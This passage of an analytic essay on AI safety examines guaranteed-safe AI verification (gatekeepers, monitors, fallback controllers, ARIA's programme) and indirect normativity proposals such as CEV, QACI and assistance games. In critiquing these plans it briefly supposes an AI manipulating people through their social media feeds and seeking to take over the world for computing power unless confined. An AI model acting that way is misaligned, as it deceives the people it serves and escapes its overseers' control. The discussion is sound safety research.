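Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but they also argue that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, then presumably nobody can ensure safety by any method. That doesn't clearly follow. Doctors have no model of how each drug affects every organ, but they have good evidence that many drugs are safe because trials tested them on thousands of people. This evidence rests on the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones, which researchers can state explicitly without a model of the body.

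They also argue that good models of the world must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's model might also be spread over billions of weights that no one can audit.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better answer by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. The dam's model gives only a range for tomorrow's level, and the proof holds as long as the river stays within it. The drawback is that the verifier rejects many plans that would have been safe, and in some settings it would reject all of them. If a model of traffic allows other drivers to do anything, no car can be proved safe on any road. Engineers then have to assume that other drivers won't,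 for example, swerve across the median, and the proof fails if someone does.

Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme based on the plan, replied that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that a proof need not cover a long period. In one design, a capable AI runs the system while a simple, trusted controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove that after the AI's next couple of steps, the simple controller could still take over and recover.

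Hatfield-Dodds answered in a comment that such precautions would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. This seems too harsh. The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks whether its conditions still hold, just as the pilot of a certified aircraft still checks the fuel gauge. But safety then depends on the monitor noticing a problem in time, and that also needs to be proved.

The stronger objection in Hatfield-Dodds's comment is that supporters limit the plan to well-understood fields when they defend its feasibility, but call it essential for all advanced AI when they argue for its importance. Ammann concedes that the plan is a poor fit for chatbots and for anything that depends on what particular people do, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains. The original paper gives more ambitious examples, including household robots that ensure no harm comes to people,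 a medical adviser, and an AI that stabilises the climate.

### Proofs for a DNA machine

Both sides discuss machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating an entire human body.

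Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe DNA machines in a paper with Max Tegmark, replied that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. Being on the list is an excellent formal criterion, but it is too strict, since useful new sequences have to wait for the board. Human experts must still decide which sequences are dangerous. The criterion also doesn't cover what a buyer might do with two harmless sequences after delivery.

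Ammann suggests checking whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell, which needs less biology than simulating a body. This test would also block some helpful gene therapies. But the critics were attacking a real position, because one of the examples by Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

A commenter on Dickson's post showed that the problem also arises in software. Programmers can prove that their own software resists a whole class of attacks, but not that it will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server. To state that requirement formally, they would have to describe every system their software might affect and everything that counts as damage to those systems.

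### Proving things about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model has far too many weights for current tools to verify usefully. A gatekeeper avoids this problem because it checks only the model's outputs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes another way to avoid it. A person writes a specification, and a powerful AI produces a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The program that checks the proof can be small, like Lean's kernel, and in this case is 350 lines of Python.

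If the AI can't write the program directly, Tegmark suggests training a neural network on the task and then extracting what it has learned as ordinary code. As a demonstration, his group trained a network to add binary numbers, converted it automatically into a Python program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write verified code for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

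Those rates are a year old, and AI has since written proofs millions of lines long. But addition is easy to specify, unlike recognising pedestrians or writing letters of condolence. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will still have to deal with the risks of the unproved parts.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of safety are impossible even in principle, often citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

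Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program controlling the dam will ever send the command "open all gates". Take any program A, and write a program B that runs A with its commands disconnected and then, if A finishes, sends "open all gates". B sends the command exactly when A finishes, so the checker could tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

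The theorem is about a checker that has to be right about every program. In reply to Dickson, Omohundro wrote that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible. For example, a program C could run any other program, compare each of its commands with a list of permitted ones, and pass on only those on the list. If "open all gates" isn't on the list, C will never send it. The proof is a line or two long and holds whatever the inner program does, even if no checker could analyse that program.

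This also answers the argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI because it could run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that the same reasoning would seem to imply that every program is unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

A verifier that accepts only programs with a proof of safety will reject some safe ones. C is safe only in the sense that it can't issue the command left off the list. A sequence of permitted commands might still flood the valley, so the choice of specification matters more here than Rice's theorem.

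### Three properties that no verifier can combine

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves a more detailed result. It concerns a procedure that examines an AI system and either certifies it as aligned or doesn't, and three properties that people might want from it:

- *Soundness.* It never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Generality.* It certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
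- *Tractability.* Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

No procedure can have all three properties. For ordinary neural networks, checking that the output stays within even a simple limit for every input belongs to a class of problems that almost all computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. For idealised language models with no limit on how long they can reason, Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that is both sound and general, however long it runs, so Agarwal's claim that any two of the properties can be achieved together doesn't hold for these models.

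Agarwal also argues from the internal structure of neural networks. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks with identical outputs can still differ in alignment, and concludes that no sound verifier could judge both correctly. But the theorem's conditions also require alignment to depend only on what a system computes, and no definition of alignment can meet both conditions. The evidence for the assumption comes mostly from networks that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, and therefore don't compute the same thing.

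This mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion. The argument from computing time is enough to show that a sound and general verifier can't be fast, so no verifier has all three properties.

The more useful question is which property to give up, and Agarwal discusses each option:

- *Give up tractability.* Existing tools can check every input for networks of moderate size, but in the worst case the time they need grows exponentially.
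- *Give up generality.* The certificate can cover a limited range of inputs, or the verifier can reject some aligned systems.
- *Give up soundness.* Statistical tests can limit the probability of failure. If 3,000 random trials produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, provided that real use resembles the trials.

Supporters of guaranteed safety mostly give up generality, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. But a verifier that rejects every system is also sound and fast, so a useful verifier must be able to pass some system that people want to use.

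### Is harm impossible to specify?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely if harm is defined outside it. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about whether a case is harmful. If half of all cases are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once they know the specification's verdict. Young's theorem is that

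I(O; S) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof assumes its conclusion in the first of its two steps, which is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. The second step is that if I(O; S) equaled H(O), the specification would fully determine harm, which contradicts the first step. By definition, I(O; S) is H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known, so I(O; S) < H(O) just means that the specification doesn't settle every case. Harm's being external doesn't guarantee this. A shop's prices are external to a customer's copy of the price list, but an accurate copy still determines every price.

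Young also proposes I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. A few examples, in which half of all cases are harmful, show that it measures something else:

| Specification | Ratio | Harmful cases it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids exactly the harmful cases | 1 | none |
| Forbids exactly the harmless cases | 1 | all |
| Wrong about 10% of harmful and 10% of harmless cases | 0.53 | 10% |
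| Forbids all harmful cases and half of the harmless ones | 0.31 | none |

A specification that is always wrong gets a perfect ratio, because reversing its verdict always gives the right one. The cautious specification in the last row gets the lowest ratio, even though it permits no harm. For safety, a specification of harm only has to avoid being too permissive, and it doesn't have to be complete.

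Young's better argument is about disagreement. If doctors label the same triage decision differently, no rule that looks only at the case can match every label. That is true, but it also means there is no single standard of harm that the specification fails to capture. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions. The paper's practical advice is to build systems that stay safe when the specification is incomplete. This is sound even without the theorem, since open texture alone is a good reason to follow it. A later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), repeats the claim about harm and turns to physical limits that hold whatever the software does, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want.

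### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees, and that this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

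Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building better tools for formal modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses involving physical systems, though existing projects continue. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

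None of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. ARIA changed course because the AI industry had changed, not because an experiment failed, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the plan was always most likely to succeed in cybersecurity. "No program can read another program's memory" is a requirement on software, so engineers can state it without a model of rivers or human bodies. In an earlier American project, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a helicopter. Verification was then too slow to use widely, but AI can now do much of the work.

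Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding ways for people to inspect them, such as software that searches for surprising cases a specification would allow. One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. Doing nothing is a default, like those in the definitions of harm. If, without the AI, the dam's gates would stay shut and the valley would flood, almost any plan counts as harmless by comparison.

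Someone also has to choose the acceptable probability. Farmers who need a full reservoir in August may accept a higher risk of flooding than families living below the dam. ARIA is funding research on how such groups could deliberate and agree on a figure.

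## Can the criterion be defined by a process of human judgement?

People who deliberate about flooding can settle on a figure for acceptable risk even if nobody has defined "acceptable". Some AI researchers would likewise leave "good" undefined and formally define a procedure of human judgement whose verdict would count as the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

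Such a criterion can be exact even if nobody can work out its value. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define but impossible in practice to compute. In moral philosophy, *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) describes related "ideal-advisor" accounts, on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. AI researchers need only the weaker claim that it is good for a machine to act on such a verdict.

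### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a choice between two boxes, A and B. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions, such as knowing where the diamond is.

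Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start by carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what we would want if we

- *knew more*, as when Fred learns about box B;
- *thought faster*, since another week's thought might reveal a much simpler way to get something;
- *were more the people we wished we were*, so that if Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the plan doesn't count;
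- *had grown up farther together*, because people change one another's minds.

Extrapolated wishes guide the AI only where they largely agree. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

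One aim of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was to allow for moral progress, since practices that seem normal today may horrify later generations, as slavery horrifies people now. Another was to give the programmers no more say than anyone else. CEV is therefore only a starting point, which could be replaced or switched off if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is not a formal criterion, because the phrase "the people we wished we were" in its definition needs as much interpretation as "good". Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary program and expected to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. He also warned that a program described as extrapolating a person's volition might do something else, such as modelling the person as replaced by a potted plant and interpreting the movement of its leaves.

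### One person and several centuries

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The definition has three steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain, for example by finding the simplest program that reproduces records of how the person responds to things.
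2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person can reflect for centuries, with powerful computers to help.
3. Let U be whatever utility function the person settles on.

The AI acts on its best guess about U, so it doesn't have to run the model, much as someone could bet on the number of primes in a range without counting them.

### A question that nobody sent

The research group Orthogonal proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which doesn't require a model of a brain. It works like this:

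1. An AI creates a long random file, the "question", and sends it to a user's computer.
2. The user has a day to write another file, the "answer". The AI does nothing until the answer arrives.
3. The AI then pursues a goal whose formula refers to the answer the user would have sent if the question had been different.

The different question could be a request to write down, in mathematical form, what is good, or to leave notes for the next day. Each hypothetical answer then becomes part of the next hypothetical question. A chain of 36,500 days gives the user a century to work on the problem, but only the notes carry over from one day to the next. The chain ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase, followed by formal mathematics.

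Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, wrote this as mathematics, without relying on words such as "user" or "computer". Their formula covers every universe that a program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. A pair of programs, f and g, locates the file in a universe:

f(world) = (file, everything else)

g(another file, everything else) = the same world with the other file in it.

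Simple, fast pairs get more weight. The question is so long and random that it shouldn't occur anywhere else by chance. Each answer begins with a code calculated from the question and the rest of the answer, so the formula can identify the answer without anyone knowing its contents in advance. The final answer is a function that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score from 0 to 1.

### Why Orthogonal wants mathematics

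Suppose an AI's goal is to keep people alive, and the goal depends on the AI's own concept of "alive". As the AI learns more biology, it might replace this concept with several others, such as having a heartbeat, having an active brain and being revivable. The original goal doesn't determine which of these the AI should now care about. By contrast, a mathematical formula defines the same number regardless of what the AI learns. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues for a fully mathematical goal because "ontologies break and reshape as the AI learns and changes". (An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world.)

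One commenter on that post replied that even the foundations of mathematics could shift, and that philosophers still argue about them. This seems a minor worry, because rival foundations rarely disagree about what a particular program will print. Another commenter made the better objection that people recognise right and wrong by a fuzzy sense that no simple formula can capture. Someone who wouldn't trust a formula with their own decisions, the commenter argued, shouldn't expect one to work for an AI. McDowell's argument that moral knowledge cannot be codified leads to the same conclusion.

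But *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the formula only has to point to human values, not state them. In QACI, the user can reason as fuzzily as they like during each hypothetical day. They don't have to produce a general rule, because their final answer could be a formula that refers each decision to further hypothetical days. This answers the objection about moral reasoning, provided the formula points to the right person.

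### Asking before acting

Assistance games involve a person who is actually present. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the person act. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though nobody has programmed either as a goal.

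Suppose a robot tidying a study finds a pile of paper on the floor. It estimates a 90% chance that the owner considers the pile rubbish and a 10% chance that the owner wants to keep it as notes. The robot loses 1 point for asking because it interrupts the owner.

| Option | If rubbish (90%) | If notes (10%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
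| Ask, then do what the owner wants | 9 | −1 | 8 |

A robot that couldn't ask would throw the pile away, but asking is much better. If p is the probability that the pile is rubbish, throwing it away is worth 70p − 60 and asking is worth 10p − 1. The robot should throw the pile away if p is above 59/60 (about 98.3%), leave it alone if p is below 10%, and ask otherwise. It needs no rule about asking first, because its uncertainty makes asking worthwhile.

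Most earlier research used tiny games with about ten possible values of θ or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for much larger games, in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines games in which the two players take turns. In these games, the person's best action can depend on what the robot currently believes. For instance, an owner who knows the robot is watching might put the notes back on the desk just to show that the notes matter.

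### Finding the right person

In an assistance game, the designers decide whose actions count as a_H. The choice is simple in a laboratory, but a household robot might take instructions from a visiting child and learn the child's θ instead of the owner's. CEV refers to "humankind" and leaves the definition for later. Christiano's version depends on records of one particular person.

QACI has an advantage here because a file is an exact string of bits, with no borderline cases. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a defender of QACI argued that maximising diamonds is harder to specify than alignment with human values. It would require a definition of "diamond" that still applies after any change in the AI's model of physics, whereas QACI only has to locate some data and the person who responds to it.

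After locating the original file, the formula also has to replace it without changing anything else, then find the reply in a world that never existed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that the function for extracting a file would return "garbage" in nearly all other worlds, and that the hope is for the few successes to outweigh the noise. Attackers might also make their own copies of the file, so the later formula favours the occurrence closest in time. Nobody can run the formula to check whether these measures work, because the calculation is far too large.

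### Trusting the deliberation

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the technical decisions in Christiano's proposal are really moral ones. One is whether the modelled person should feel hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but people's sympathy for others seems to depend partly on their own ability to suffer. Someone also has to choose whom to model and how long that person should reflect.

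The choice of set-up matters only if sensible set-ups can lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. The programmers' choice of starting definition would then permanently influence the outcome, even though they have no extra vote. Adler raises the same question about ideal advisers, who might disagree however well informed they are.

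The proposals also put people in strange conditions. A kind person might not stay kind after spending three centuries alone with a computer, deciding the future of the world. QACI reduces this risk because the user starts each day as the person they are now. But a persuasive mistake in the notes could pass from one day to the next without anyone remembering how it got there.

Involving more people makes the result less dependent on one person's character, but someone has to choose how to combine their views. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a formal method that derives a rational utility function from a model of each adult's brain, then combines these functions using a rule called a social welfare function. A rule that adds up utilities and one that favours the worst-off person can give opposite results.

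Assistance games with several people have a further problem, which is that people may mislead the robot to get more of what they want. If a robot watches what two flatmates eat before it plans their meals, each has a reason to refuse food they quite like in order to get more of their favourites. They miss those meals by doing so, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how far such losses discourage people from misleading the robot. An assistance game with one person avoids these difficulties by assuming that the person already knows what they want, so it doesn't help someone who needs to think about it.

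### Guessing the result

Supporters of QACI say that a guess at its result is enough, in reply to the objection that nobody could calculate it. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives the example of guessing whether a boy in a room is thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. Anyone can make a sensible guess, even though a complete calculation might have to start from the Big Bang.

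This shows that a useful estimate doesn't require the full calculation, but it doesn't show that the estimate will be good enough. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰) with a proven error of less than one part in 10²⁹, but no theorem limits the error in a guess about what someone would conclude after a century of thought. Goodhart's law also applies, with the AI's estimate of each action's score as the proxy.

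Leake suggests that the AI could ask people when it is unsure. But it could also get information about people by provoking them, for example by changing their social media feeds and watching how they react, because it might not yet have learned that they would object. *The Pointers Problem* lists manipulation among the main dangers of goals that refer to human goals.

QACI protects the definition from manipulation, since nothing the AI does can change which answer is correct, but it doesn't protect the rest of the world. Leake writes that the AI would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, so it would have to be strictly confined. It would be allowed to output only a single action, probably one that builds and launches a better AI. Such an action would leave little chance to correct a mistake. In the discussion of Orthogonal's plan, the same defender replied that a weaker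 system could instead produce written advice, which people could at least read before acting.

### When the model of people is wrong

The robot in the study has to interpret its owner's behaviour as well as the answers to its questions. Suppose it assumes that people step on rubbish 70% of the time and on their notes 10% of the time, and it sees the owner step on the pile. The probability that the pile is rubbish becomes

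(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.4%,

which is just high enough for the robot to throw the pile away without asking. But if this owner never looks down and steps on everything, the footprint is no evidence at all. The probability is still 90%, so throwing the pile away is worth 3 points instead of the 8 from asking. The robot's uncertainty made it careful, and a wrong model of people removed the uncertainty.

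More observation doesn't reliably correct this kind of error, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants. If the robot's initial probabilities exclude the correct θ, no evidence will lead the robot to it. As a precaution, the robot can track how well it understands the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions robots that lose confidence in a situation and choose not to act. This helps when the behaviour is puzzling, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the robot expected people to step on rubbish.

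Yudkowsky likewise wanted CEV to fail visibly if the AI couldn't predict people's moral judgements. This is sensible, but programmers can test only predictions about real people. A program that matches a person's responses for a year might still differ from them after centuries of reflection, when there is nothing to compare it with. QACI has the same weakness, because the AI has to guess what the user would have done on days that never happened.

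### The complexity of people

Engineers who verify software have a more general reason to be wary of specifications that refer to people. People didn't evolve to be understandable to a computer, so they resemble the worst old, undocumented software. Complex specifications tend to need complex programs and even longer proofs, which may have to consider how every two parts interact. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts, from 45 pairs for ten parts to 499,500 for a thousand.

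The pointer idea is a partial reply. A goal such as "help these people get what they want" can be much simpler than what they want, so the specification needn't describe their values. But a proof that an AI's actions meet this goal would still have to establish what those people want, or would want after reflection, so the complexity moves to the proof or its assumptions.

Software engineers can sometimes remove a complicated part from a specification. If they verify a C program together with its compiler and the hardware, the final theorem can describe what the machine does without mentioning C. A mistake in their description of C will either make the proof fail or not matter. Similarly, an AI might develop a detailed model of people for its own use while its main specification doesn't mention them.

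This works for C because the machine's purpose has nothing to do with C. The purpose of an AI that serves people depends on what they want, so a specification that leaves them out needs some other goal that reliably turns out well for them. For the dam, that goal was the limit on the water level, though people had to choose the limit.
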